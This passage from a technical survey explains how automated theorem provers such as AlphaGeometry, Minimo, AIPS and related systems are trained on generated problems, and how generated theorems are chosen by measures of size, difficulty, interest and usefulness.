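None of the 30 test problems appeared in the generated data, but some well-known theorems did. Trinh and colleagues say the theorems appeared because construction steps such as taking a centroid can reproduce their premises by chance. Most of the generated diagrams lack the symmetry that people favour in their problems. The team sees this as an advantage because the data covers more kinds of configuration.

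Generating such data no longer takes a huge computing cluster. Zhu and colleagues produced one million problems with auxiliary constructions in 28 hours on 50 processor threads, or about 5 seconds of processor time each. AlphaGeometry's run took about 48 minutes of processor time per problem with auxiliary constructions, though it also produced ten times as many problems without them. Part of the difference is due to the engine, which Zhu and colleagues rewrote in C++ and report is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's.

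### Training and proof search

The network is a transformer with 151 million parameters, about the size of the smaller GPT-f models. Trinh and colleagues trained it from scratch, without any human text. Each training example is a line of text with the premises first, then the conclusion, then the proof. The network learns to continue the text one symbol at a time, which is a form of behaviour cloning. They trained it first on all 100 million proofs, and then on only the 9 million with auxiliary constructions, because the network only constructs points during the search.

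To prove a new theorem, the engine and the network take turns:

1. The engine computes the deductive closure of the problem. If this contains the conclusion, the search is over.
2. If not, the network reads the problem, together with any constructions made so far, and writes one new construction.
3. The engine adds the new object and computes the closure again.

The engine fails to prove the altitude theorem on its own. The network then constructs the point where BH meets AC, and the engine completes the proof. Proving the third problem of the 2015 IMO took three such constructions.

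The program explores many partial solutions in parallel using beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising options after each round. AlphaGeometry kept 512 partial solutions, generated 32 constructions for each, and continued for up to 16 rounds. A full round could therefore produce 512 × 32 = 16,384 candidates, which the program ranked by the probability the network gave them. Four graphics processors ran copies of the network, and 10,000 ordinary processors ran the engine for all 30 problems.

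The network's mistakes are fairly harmless because it only proposes objects, while the engine carries out every deduction. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false proof pass. A flaw in the engine would be more serious. Lample and colleagues discovered such a flaw in their own system when their network "proved" that 2 = 3.

### Results on olympiad problems

The main test was IMO-AG-30, the set of 30 olympiad problems introduced at the start of the report. These results are from Trinh and colleagues:

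| Prover | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules | 7 |
| Geometric rules and human heuristics | 9 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| Geometric rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same engine with human heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry with 20% of the data | 21 |

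Wu's method translates the whole problem into polynomial equations and does not produce a readable proof. The human heuristics are 18 rules for adding points. One rule extends AO beyond O by its own length when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular.

Seven of AlphaGeometry's 25 solutions came from adding algebra to the engine, which involved no learning. The trained network then let the engine solve 11 more problems than it could alone, but only 7 more than it could with the human heuristics. The second comparison is fairer, because the heuristics also add points and had a similar amount of computing time. Even so, the heuristics may be a weak baseline, since Duan, Liang and colleagues report in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that adding points at random is enough for silver-medal performance.

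GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing, but its constructions helped the engine solve only one more problem. AlphaGeometry's much smaller network was trained on millions of proofs produced by the same engine. Trinh and colleagues point out that whether a construction is good depends on what the particular engine can do with it, and the altitude theorem is a simple example.

They give the same explanation for the effect of pretraining. Without it, the network learned only from the 9 million proofs with auxiliary constructions, and AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems instead of 25. The team concludes that learning to predict the engine's ordinary deductions makes the network better at choosing constructions. This is plausible, but the network without pretraining also trained for 1 million steps instead of 11 million, which might account for some or all of the drop.

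Without the second phase of training, which used only proofs with constructions, the system solved two fewer problems. Such a small difference could be due to chance, since there were 30 problems and a single result for each version.

The other experiments are somewhat encouraging for builders with smaller budgets. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, or about 20 million proofs. It also solved 21 when it kept 8 partial solutions instead of 512, and again when it stopped after two rounds instead of 16. The last result means at least 7 of the 11 problems the network added need no more than two constructions. This fits the training data, in which long chains of constructions are rare.

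A second test used 231 problems from textbooks, regional olympiads and famous theorems. AlphaGeometry solved 228, the engine with human heuristics solved 213, and the engine alone solved 198. Most of these problems need no learned constructions, so the set is a weak test of the network's value. The results do show that a prover trained on random diagrams is not limited to one kind of competition problem.

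### Four ingredients for another field

Trinh and colleagues believe that their method can work outside geometry. They list four things that a new field would need:

- an implementation of its objects and definitions
- a program that samples random premises
- a symbolic engine that derives consequences from them
- a traceback procedure for that engine

With these ingredients, a generator could produce theorems with auxiliary constructions in the same way, by moving premises that aren't needed to state the conclusion into the proof. Trinh and colleagues expect each ingredient to take serious work. In combinatorics, for example, formal versions of the basic objects were still at an early stage in 2024, which made it hard to sample premises. Building a strong engine also requires deep knowledge of the field, so the method needs human engineering in place of human proofs.

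Inequalities are a natural next candidate. Trinh and colleagues themselves show how the proof of a 1964 olympiad inequality fits their framework. AIPS, the inequality prover by Wei and colleagues, appeared a few months later and has a version of each ingredient:

| Ingredient | AlphaGeometry | AIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Points, lines and circles | Algebraic expressions, mostly in three or four variables |
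| Sampler | Random constructions | Random expressions, made symmetric by rotating the variables |
| Engine | Geometric rules and linear algebra | Classical inequalities and rules for rewriting |
| Traceback | Search for minimal premises | Record of how each inequality arose |

The sampler combines variables using basic operations, then adds the versions of the result with the variables rotated. One starting expression is √(a² + 2bc) + √(b² + 2ca) + √(c² + 2ab).

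The engine looks for parts of an expression that it can replace with something larger or smaller. In xyz/(x + y + z), with positive variables, a larger denominator makes the fraction smaller, so a lower bound for x + y + z gives an upper bound for the fraction. By AM–GM, x + y + z is at least 3(xyz)^(1/3), so the fraction is at most (xyz)^(2/3)/3. The engine applies its inequalities to every part of the expression where it can determine whether increasing that part makes the whole expression larger or smaller.

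Two features of geometry do not carry over to algebra. The first is that the engine can derive every fact its rules allow. A geometric diagram has finitely many points, so the engine eventually runs out of new facts, whereas an algebraic expression can be rewritten forever. AIPS has to stop after at most 25 rounds and favors short inequalities along the way, so its designers decide which consequences it explores.

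AIPS also lacks auxiliary constructions, which AlphaGeometry's traceback was mainly designed to identify. AIPS stores each generated inequality in a tree and can recover its proof from there, but it does not move anything from the premises into the proof. Its network only ranks subgoals and never proposes a new term or substitution, so AIPS does not test whether networks can learn constructions outside geometry from synthetic data.

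The AIPS engine solved 4 of 20 olympiad inequalities with a search that tried all options in order, and 7 with a simple rule that prioritized expressions with little nesting. Wei and colleagues first trained the network to predict the amount of nesting, and the engine again solved 7 using the network. They then ran AIPS on 1,000 generated problems and updated the network after each success. After four days, AIPS had solved 892 of these problems, and it now solved 10 of the olympiad inequalities.

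The rise from 7 to 10 is the best evidence in the experiment that generated inequalities are useful for training. But neither AIPS's engine nor its network relies on axioms alone. The network was built on Llemma, a language model already trained on mathematics, whereas AlphaGeometry's network started from random weights.

Eight months after AIPS, *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* presented LIPS, which solved 16 of the same 20 problems without any training on generated inequalities. LIPS divides the work roughly as AlphaGeometry does. Symbolic tools try every way of applying a fixed list of known inequalities and discard any step that leads to a false statement. GPT-4o, a model trained on human text, suggests ways to rewrite the goal. These rewrites are the equivalent of auxiliary constructions, and there are infinitely many to choose from, as there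 are with auxiliary points. In the same tests, established algebra solvers decided 12 of the 20 problems without any learning, but they did not produce readable proofs. Neither AIPS nor LIPS uses a network trained from scratch on generated inequalities to propose rewrites of the goal, which would be the closest counterpart to AlphaGeometry.

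## Letting the prover pose its own conjectures

AlphaGeometry's method needs a new sampler and a new symbolic engine for every field, whereas Minimo needs only the field's axioms, written in its formal language, because the network that guides the proof search also generates the problems. The problems can therefore get harder as the prover improves, while the forward proposer's theorems do not get harder during training. Poesia and colleagues designed Minimo to pose conjectures that are difficult but not impossible for its current prover.

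A single transformer does three jobs: it writes the conjectures and supplies both the policy and the value that guide the search. It has 8.45 million parameters, about an eighteenth as many as AlphaGeometry's network, and starts with random weights. Each round of training has four stages:

1. The network writes 200 conjectures.
2. A Monte Carlo tree search tries to prove each one.
3. A program sorts the proved conjectures by difficulty and extracts further theorems from the searches, including the failed ones.
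4. The network trains on the results, and the next round begins.

### How an untrained network writes valid statements

Without constraints on its output, a network with random weights would write gibberish. Minimo prevents this with dependent type theory, the kind of formal language that Lean also uses. Every expression has a type, such as "number" or "statement", which determines where it can appear. For instance, an equality needs two expressions of the same type.

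Before the network writes each token, a program works out which tokens could continue the statement and rules out all the others. The network then chooses among the rest. This simplified example from arithmetic uses s(n) for the number after n:

| Statement so far | Type needed next | Some of the allowed choices |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Statement | an equality; "for every number n, ..." |
| _ = _ | Number | 0, s(_), _ + _ |
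| s(_) = _ | Number | 0, s(_), _ + _ |
| s(0) = _ | Number | 0, s(_), _ + _ |
| s(0) = 0 | None | (finished) |

The type rules guarantee that a conjecture makes sense, but not that it is true. They prevent the network from writing s(0) = (0 = 0), because the right-hand side would be a statement instead of a number. They still allow s(0) = 0, which means that 1 = 0 and is false.

Unlike the forward proposer and AlphaGeometry's generator, Minimo can therefore pose false conjectures, and the prover can use up its whole search on one without finding anything. The prover can also fail on true conjectures. It often does at first, because the policy and value function haven't learned anything yet and the search is nearly blind.

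### Learning from failed searches

Minimo gets training data from failed searches by hindsight relabelling, the idea behind Aygün and colleagues' hindsight goals, but its searches start from its own conjectures instead of human ones. Poesia and colleagues illustrate the method with the false conjecture 2 + 1 = 0. The prover cannot reach this goal, but it can derive facts about 2 + 1 along the way. Two axioms of arithmetic are enough, n + 0 = n and n + s(m) = s(n + m):

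1. Since 1 is s(0), the second axiom gives 2 + 1 = s(2 + 0).
2. The first axiom gives 2 + 0 = 2.
3. Substituting this into the first result gives 2 + 1 = s(2), or 2 + 1 = 3.

The program now replaces the goal 2 + 1 = 0 with 2 + 1 = 3 and removes any steps that the new proof does not need. For example, if the prover had also derived 0 + 0 = 0, the program would remove that step. The result is a correct proof of a true statement, and it provides examples for all three of the network's jobs. The conjecturer gets 2 + 1 = 3 as an example of a provable statement. The policy learns which steps to take when the goal is 2 + 1 = 3. The value function learns that the states along this path lead to a proof of that goal.

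### Which conjectures count as hard

Minimo measures the difficulty of a proved conjecture by the likelihood of its proof, which is the probability that the current policy assigns to the whole sequence of steps. If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the steps of a three-step proof, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. A proof with a lower likelihood would count as harder.

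After each round, the program labels the 10% of proved conjectures with the least likely proofs as hard and the 50% with the most likely proofs as easy. The rest form a middle group. If the prover solved 120 of its 200 conjectures, 12 would be hard, 60 easy and 48 in between. The network learns to write conjectures that match a given label, and in the next round the program gives it the label "hard".

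Because the labels are relative to the current policy, the standard for "hard" rises automatically as the policy improves. Once the network has learned to prove a certain kind of conjecture, the proofs become more likely under the policy and those conjectures are no longer labeled "hard".

The measure cannot distinguish a proof with one surprising step from a long proof made of routine steps. A two-step proof whose steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.03 has a likelihood of 0.027. A proof with ten steps at 0.7 each has almost the same likelihood, 0.028, though none of its steps is hard to find. A network rewarded for unlikely proofs can therefore earn more reward just by making proofs longer.

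### Results in three fields

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. The group axioms include x · y = y · x, so they describe only commutative groups. In each field they ran five rounds of 200 conjectures, with up to 1,000 search expansions per conjecture. That makes 1,000 conjectures per field, compared with AlphaGeometry's 100 million theorems. The work took 288 GPU hours.

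Every batch has a hardest 10%, so the labels can't be used to tell whether conjectures get harder from one round to the next. To measure that, the same version of the network must be used to rate the difficulty of conjectures from different rounds. By this measure, Minimo's conjectures became harder, and its prover improved at the same time.

Without hindsight relabelling, the conjectures became easy, probably because the network then learns only from the conjectures it proves. An untrained prover proves few, and nearly all of those are trivial. If it proves 40 out of 200, only four get the "hard" label, and those four may be nearly as trivial as the rest. The conjecturer then learns to write more problems like them, and the prover learns little from these. Relabelling prevents this because a search can yield useful theorems even when the conjecture was false or too difficult.

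The team also tested the prover on two sets of theorems written by people. The first set consists of propositional logic theorems from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. The team reports 35 theorems in this set but lists only 30. The second set consists of 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, an online game in which players build up arithmetic from its axioms in Lean. The prover's success on these theorems rose as training went on, although it had practised only on its own conjectures.

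This is a clean example of transfer, since neither the network nor its training problems contained any human mathematics beyond the axioms. But the test sets are small, so one theorem changes the score by about 3 percentage points on the first set and 10 on the second. The theorems use the same axioms the network trained on, so the test doesn't measure transfer between fields.

### Difficulty by padding

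In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5 during training, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Part of this growth came from padding, in which the network makes a statement longer without making it more interesting.

Padding is easy in group theory. The axiom 1 · x = x has a one-step proof. The statement 1 · (1 · (1 · x)) = x adds nothing new, but its proof takes three steps. If the policy gives each step a probability of 0.5, the proof's likelihood falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the padded statement counts as harder. Unneeded premises have a similar effect because they give the prover more facts to combine, so the policy has to divide its probability among more steps.

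The problem extends beyond Minimo. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* reports that conjecturers in self-play tend to produce artificially complex theorems that are not fundamental. Proving such theorems gives the prover some practice, but mostly in steps it already knows.

Minimo also uses the theorems it proves only to train its network. It keeps no lemmas and starts every proof from the axioms, so a fact that took nine steps to prove takes nine steps each time a later proof needs it. Since 2024, researchers have tried to fix both problems by judging theorems on usefulness as well as difficulty. Other systems, such as Dong and Ma's STP, run versions of the loop at a much larger scale, but they start from language models pretrained on human text.

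### Rewarding useful theorems

In *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a test of usefulness to Minimo's loop. In their system, UseFor, a theorem is useful if later proofs can reuse it and if having it makes those proofs more likely. By this standard, 1 · (1 · (1 · x)) = x should do badly, because few later proofs would need it.

Kasriel and colleagues trained the model from scratch in the same three fields as Minimo and evaluated the usefulness of its theorems in two ways. Intrinsic usefulness is how often the system's own proofs use a theorem as a lemma. A large language model judges extrinsic usefulness. They report that the system produced many theorems that were useful by both measures.

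The intrinsic measure is more informative for someone building a prover, because it records how the theorems were used in actual proofs. The extrinsic score comes from a language model trained on human mathematics, which may rate a theorem highly because it looks familiar. This human knowledge doesn't affect the prover's training, but it makes the extrinsic score weaker evidence that the theorems help a prover.

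A language model can also provide the measure of interest. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes EvoAbstract, a method in which a language model writes programs that score how worthwhile a mathematical concept is. These programs led to better discovery of concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than scores fixed in advance. The scores draw on the human text the language model was trained on, so this is not training from axioms alone.

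### Growing a library from three axioms

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, built an agent that keeps its most useful theorems as lemmas. It works in propositional logic with three axioms, in which A, B and C can be any formulas and ¬ means "not":

- Axiom 1: A → (B → A)
- Axiom 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Axiom 3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

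The only inference rule is modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. These axioms are enough to prove every valid formula of propositional logic, but even obvious facts can need roundabout proofs.

The agent builds a proof on a stack, a list in which it can reach only the most recent items. It has four actions. Three of them put an axiom on the stack, and the fourth applies modus ponens to the top two formulas and replaces them with the result. A program finds the substitution that makes the two formulas fit together, so the agent never has to write a formula. The proof of A → A, for example, takes five actions:

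| Action | Formula added to the stack |
|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | P → (Q → P) |
| Axiom 1 | R → (S → R) |
| Axiom 2 | (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) |
| Modus ponens | (R → S) → (R → R) |
| Modus ponens | P → P |

In the fourth action, the program matches R → (S → R) with the first part of axiom 2, so A and C become R and B becomes S. In the fifth, it matches P → (Q → P) with R → S, so R becomes P.

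Whenever the stack contains exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem and the actions so far are its proof. The agent adds each such theorem to a collection of goals. It starts the collection with theorems reached by random actions, then repeatedly picks a goal at random and tries to prove it. If it reaches other theorems instead, it learns from their proofs. This is hindsight relabelling again, but here it also supplies all the goals. Unlike Minimo, the agent never searches for a proof of a false conjecture, because it has already proved every goal.

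#### Choosing the lemmas

After a period of training, which Ota and colleagues call a generation, a program selects theorems for the library in two steps. It first discards any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, it discards (A → B) → (A → B) if the collection contains A → A. This also removes some kinds of padding.

It then ranks the remaining theorems by how unreliably the agent proves them. If the agent has tried a theorem n times and succeeded m times, its score is

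(m + 1) / (n + 2),

and the theorems with the lowest scores enter the library. The added constants keep the program from drawing conclusions from very few attempts. A theorem that the agent has tried once without success scores 1/3, while one it has failed to prove 20 times scores 1/22 and has priority. The idea is to keep theorems that the agent found once, perhaps by luck, and would have trouble finding again.

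Each library theorem becomes a new action that puts the theorem on the stack. The team limited every attempt to seven actions, which allows at most four axioms or lemmas and three uses of modus ponens. A first-generation proof can therefore use at most four axioms. In the second generation, each lemma can stand for four axioms, so the limit rises to 16.

The experiment had six generations, each with 204,800 attempts. The program added 20 theorems to the library after the first generation, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and finally none, for a total of 38. New actions change the network's list of options, so the team kept only the library between generations and trained a new network from random weights each time.

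#### What the agent found

The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 (30%) of the 30 problems that Poesia and colleagues had collected from Kleene's textbook. GPT-5 proved 7 (about 23%) with high reasoning effort and a single attempt at each problem.

Ota and colleagues use this comparison to show that the problems are hard in this formal system. It is not a fair contest between provers, because the agent made more than a million attempts in total, though it never saw the 30 problems. They also did not run Minimo in the same system, so the 30% figure does not show whether keeping lemmas works better than Minimo's approach.

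One of the 30 problems shows how much the formal system adds to the difficulty. The agent's language has no symbol for "if and only if", so the fact that B implies A whenever A and B are equivalent becomes

¬((A → B) → ¬(B → A)) → (B → A).

GPT-5 at high effort failed to prove this, although the original statement is obvious to a person. It succeeded when the prompt included the agent's library.

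The library also raised the scores of GPT-4o and of GPT-5 at every level of effort. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a language model's opinion, because the theorems led to new proofs that a checker accepted. But the experiment compared using the 38 lemmas with using none, so it does not show whether the selection rule picked better lemmas than a random sample of the agent's discoveries, or how the library compares with a list written by a logician.

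Some of the lemmas that helped GPT-5 do not look useful. To prove A → (¬A → B), it used two of them:

- Lemma 1: ¬A → (A → B)
- Lemma 2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

The first is a well-known principle, that anything follows from a contradiction. The second is only axiom 2 with an extra premise, D, that plays no part in the rest. In Minimo's output it would look like padding, but here the extra premise does some work. One way to complete the proof is as follows:

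1. Apply lemma 2 to lemma 1, with A in the place of D. The result is A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)).
2. Apply axiom 2 to this, which gives (A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B)).
3. The part before the main arrow, A → (¬A → A), is a case of axiom 1, so A → (¬A → B) follows.

A filter that removed every theorem with an unneeded premise would have discarded lemma 2. This supports judging a theorem by what it contributes to later proofs, as UseFor does, rather than by its appearance.

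Ota and colleagues have tested the method only in one small system. They have not yet tried it on first-order logic or set theory, where there are many more possible lemmas and each new action widens the search.

### Conjecturing the missing step of an induction

Minimo conjectures whole problems. *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch* (Gauthier and Urban, 2025) instead trains a network to conjecture the key step in the proof of a given problem. The problems require induction, which proves that a property holds for every natural number by showing that it holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The key step is finding the right property, called the induction predicate, after which an automatic prover can often check both parts.

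Take the sum 0 + 1 + ... + x, written v(x), and the claim that it always equals (x² + x)/2. A suitable predicate is

x² + x = 2 · v(x).

The equation x² + x = 2 · v(x) holds for 0, where both sides are 0. If it holds for x, then adding 2(x + 1) to both sides gives (x + 1)² + (x + 1) on the left and 2 · v(x + 1) on the right, so it also holds for x + 1. Harder problems need predicates that are much less similar to the claim, and some solutions combined as many as 11 predicates.

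#### Where the problems came from

The 16,197 problems come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of more than 350,000 sequences. For many of these sequences, an earlier system by the same group had found a short program and a fast one. Each problem is to prove that the two programs always give the same output. People chose the sequences, but machines wrote the programs and the equations. The system had checked the programs on only a limited number of terms, so some of the equations may be false.

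The experiment as a whole is not axiom-only training, because it would have no problems without the catalogue. But the network learned to write the predicates without any human examples.

#### The learning loop

A program generated the first predicates by brute force. It listed short expressions, combined them at random into equations and inequalities, and kept mostly those that were true for a range of small numbers. It then gave lists of four predicates to Z3, an established automatic prover, which had 200 milliseconds to solve the problem with their help. Z3 solved 2,506 problems this way.

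A small translation network then trained on the solved problems, with the problem as its input and the predicates as its output. It wrote 240 suggestions for each of the 16,197 problems, Z3 tested them, and the network trained again on the enlarged set of solutions. Before each round of training, the program removed any predicate that a proof did not need. It kept the shortest solution to each problem and, in later runs, the fastest as well. Gauthier and Urban ran this loop for three months on one machine with four graphics processors:

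| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Z3, CVC5 and Vampire, up to 60 seconds | 2,265 |
| Brute-force predicates | 2,506 |
| Standard provers and hand-written predicates | 5,079 |
| Learning loop | 5,565 |
| All methods together | 6,351 |

The hand-written predicates are a strong baseline. Most of them state that the two programs agree on several consecutive numbers. The best version used four numbers, and with it Z3 solved 4,064 problems in at most 10 seconds each. The loop's lead over all such methods is fairly small, but it solved 1,272 problems that they did not and missed 786 that they solved.

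The loop's total, like Lample and colleagues' 91.3% on textbook identities, counts every problem solved at any point while training on those same problems. The final network could solve 5,372 of the problems within 48 seconds each, but it had trained on solutions to most of these, and Gauthier and Urban note that it memorises solutions well. Neither the total nor the final network's score measures performance on new sequences.

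There is better evidence of generalisation in the way that one idea spread. After about 40 rounds, the network came up with a predicate that includes the equation

v(x + 1) = v(x) + 2 · w(x),

where v and w are the sequences produced by two programs. One problem it solves has v(0) = 1 and v(x + 1) = 5 · v(x) + 10, while w(x) = 7 · 5ˣ. The task is to show that v(x) + 2 equals half of w(x), rounded down. Replacing v(x + 1) in the predicate with 5 · v(x) + 10 gives 4 · v(x) + 10 = 2 · w(x), so w(x) = 2 · v(x) + 5. Half of that is v(x) + 2.5, which rounds down to v(x) + 2.

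The predicate contains none of the numbers in this problem, so it can also work for other problems. For example, it helps with the sequence defined by v(0) = 0 and v(x + 1) = 6 · v(x) + 6 when w(x) = 3 · 6ˣ. Within ten rounds, the number of solutions containing the pattern v(x + 1) = w(x) + v(x) + ... rose from 1 to 31.

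## Choosing which generated theorems to train on

Generators can produce far more theorems than a prover can train on, and very few of them resemble anything people have chosen to prove. Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, generated proofs in propositional logic from the same three axioms as Ota and colleagues. Two runs produced about 52 million proofs and recovered 544 of 1,374 human theorems from set.mm, or roughly one for every 100,000 proofs.

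Training a new prover to test each selection rule is expensive, so builders usually rely on cheaper criteria, as with the forward proposer.

### Size, difficulty and diversity

Size is usually the number of symbols in a statement, and simple measures like this work fairly well. Wernhard ranked nearly 10,000 generated lemmas in three ways, and putting the least nested first gave the highest share of human theorems among the top 64 or so.

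But many of the shortest statements are trivial, such as A → A, so a generator can satisfy a size limit without producing anything worth learning. Size also depends on notation. For example, Ota and colleagues showed a long version of a simple fact about equivalence.

Difficulty is how often a reference prover fails. Wernhard ran Vampire and two configurations of E on each theorem, with time limits of 1, 10 and 60 minutes, and defined

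rating = 1 − (number of successful runs) / 9.

A theorem that only Vampire proves, and only in the 60-minute run, has a rating of 8/9.

A generator can raise this score by padding its theorems or by exploiting weaknesses of the reference prover. For example, neither Vampire nor E could prove the theorem stoic3 within an hour, so its rating is 1. But it appeared in both runs described above and in all 13 of Wernhard's later runs with added lemmas. Ratings from a fixed prover also become outdated as the trained prover improves. Minimo avoids this by using its own current policy to rate theorems.

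The simplest measure of diversity is the share of theorems that are not duplicates. Padding makes this measure unreliable too, because every padded version of a theorem is a different statement. INT's results suggest counting kinds of proof instead, for example by the order in which proofs apply axioms.

Firoiu and colleagues argue that the three criteria together are not enough, because factoring problems meet them all. Suppose a generator multiplies two 300-digit primes and outputs the theorem that the product has a factor other than 1 and itself. The generator can prove this using the primes it started with, but a prover would have to find them.

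The harm that factoring problems do depends on how the prover learns. Firoiu and colleagues' prover discards its failed searches, so these problems would waste search time but not affect its network. A network trained to reproduce the generator's proofs, as AlphaGeometry's is, would be trained on the factors themselves and could do little except memorise them.

### Attempts to define interest

Programs that invent mathematical concepts have needed a measure of how interesting a concept is since the 1970s. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) compared five of these programs. The oldest was Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, which started with 115 concepts, such as sets, and used 242 rules of thumb to invent more. One rule raised a concept's score if there were interesting conjectures about it, and another lowered the score if repeated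 searches found few examples. AM came up with prime numbers and with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that adding two primes can produce any even number from 4 upwards.

AM depended heavily on its user, who could mark a concept as interesting by naming it. Of the 43 rules that scored concepts, 33 gave a concept interest that had been assigned elsewhere, so the search tended to stay near the user's choices. If Lenat showed an interest in division, AM became much more likely to find prime numbers. Its discoveries are therefore weak evidence that the rules could identify interesting mathematics on their own.

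Colton and colleagues identified six notions of interest in the five programs. Each can be gamed:

| Notion | A way to measure it | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | No known example contradicts the conjecture | Add conditions that almost no example meets |
| Novelty | No earlier result is the same or implies it | Join unrelated facts into one statement |
| Surprise | The two sides of an equivalence come from different concepts | Define one side in a needlessly roundabout way |
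| Applicability | Many known examples meet the conditions | Use conditions that everything meets |
| Comprehensibility | The definition takes few steps | Produce only trivial facts |
| Utility | It helps with a task the user has set | Make small variations on the user's example |

Plausibility matters little for theorems that come with proofs. The other measures can be used in opposite ways. Colton and colleagues give the example of even prime numbers, which one program might rate as dull because there is only one, and another might rate as interesting for the same reason.

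Graffiti, a program that conjectures inequalities about graphs, has a more reliable novelty test. It keeps a new upper bound on a quantity only if the bound is lower than every earlier one for at least one graph in its database. More than 60 papers have investigated its conjectures, although it started from concepts that people already found interesting.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn a measure of how interesting a concept is. In their environment, FERMAT, a program combines concepts, states conjectures and sends them to the Z3 solver. A language model writes small programs that score concepts, and an evolutionary search keeps and modifies the best ones. The researchers tested each scoring program by letting it guide 60-second runs and counting how many items it rediscovered from a list of human mathematics.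 The number theory list had 180 items from a textbook, and the finite fields list had 67.

| Measure of interest | Starting from zero and successor | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Learned by evolutionary search | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Learned by EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

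Preferring concepts with few construction steps was the best of the fixed rules, which further supports simple measures of size. The learned measures did better, especially when the starting concepts included arithmetic. EvoAbstract, which also lets the language model store reusable pieces of code, was not clearly better than the plain search. Its average of 24.0 over four runs had a standard deviation of 10.5.

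Choosing by novelty did about as well as random choice, but the experiment is not a fair test of novelty. The published formula gives a higher score to a concept whose examples match those of many other concepts, which is the opposite of novelty.

The search also used the lists of human mathematics as its target, so the programs learned to predict what people put in textbooks. Even so, the best programs overrated equality and produced many redundant or empty statements. No prover was trained on the results, so the experiment does not show whether high-scoring theorems are good training data.

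### Usefulness in later proofs

Use in other proofs can also be a sign of a theorem's value. Firoiu and colleagues proposed rewarding a generator for theorems that help to prove others, but did not test the idea. UseFor later added this kind of reward to Minimo's loop. Wernhard measures how much a lemma shortens a collection of proofs, which requires no trained network.

Wernhard's generator constructs proofs first and then works out what they prove. Each proof is a tree whose leaves are axioms and whose branching points apply modus ponens to two smaller proofs. If modus ponens can't be applied to those two proofs, the program drops the tree and never builds on it. There are 2,814,669 possible trees with seven uses of modus ponens, but only 198,617 are valid proofs, and these prove 5,282 different theorems.

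To find lemmas, the program takes a large set of generated proofs and stores every repeated part once. A part with s steps that appears in r places saves

(r − 1) · s

steps. Both numbers refer to the compressed collection, so the steps of a smaller stored lemma do not count again.

Take the law (B → C) → ((A → B) → (A → C)), which lets a proof chain two implications together. Deriving it from the axioms takes three uses of modus ponens. If the derivation appears in six places, writing it out every time takes 18 steps. Storing it once takes three, which saves 15. Here is how this lemma compares with three imaginary ones:

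| Lemma | Steps | Places | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chaining law | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| A very common one-step fact | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| A longer derivation | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| A long derivation that nothing else uses | 40 | 1 | 0 |

A program that selects for difficulty might rate the 40-step derivation highly, but this measure gives it a score of zero. The measure still depends on the quality of the proofs in the collection. If a generator pads the proofs of thousands of theorems with the same useless steps, those steps will score highly as a lemma.

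Straightforward enumeration recovered 554 of the 1,374 human theorems. Adding compression lemmas as extra axioms recovered another 143. Runs with combinators, which are ready-made patterns for combining proofs, brought the total to 734, or 53%.

Wernhard also compared selection rules by repeating the 13 lemma runs with candidates ranked mainly by formula size instead of compression. Together, these runs recovered 94 additional human theorems, compared with 143 for compression, although ranking by size did better in seven of the 13 individual runs. The comparison probably overstates compression's advantage, because Wernhard had picked the 13 settings from 100 trials for how well they worked together with compression.

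The lemmas also helped other provers, which had an hour for each theorem. These are results for five of the seven lemma sets tested:

| Lemmas supplied | Targets that follow directly from one lemma | Vampire | E | leanCoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,023 | 906 | 90 |
| 100 | 62 | 1,290 | 893 | 527 |
| 200 | 70 | 1,250 | 936 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 1,180 | 865 | 557 |
| 4,000 | 227 | 1,091 | 969 | 601 |
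| 12,000 | 254 | 1,064 | 935 | 609 |

With 100 lemmas, Vampire proved 267 more theorems. At most 62 of these could have been special cases of a lemma, so most of the gain came from using lemmas inside longer proofs. Larger sets of lemmas helped Vampire less, presumably because it had more irrelevant facts to combine. But leanCoP, a simpler prover that cannot freely reuse what it has proved, generally did better with larger sets.

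These results are about using lemmas as extra axioms in a proof search. A lemma that shortens proofs may also be a good training example, but Wernhard did not test this by training a network.

### A graph of theorems

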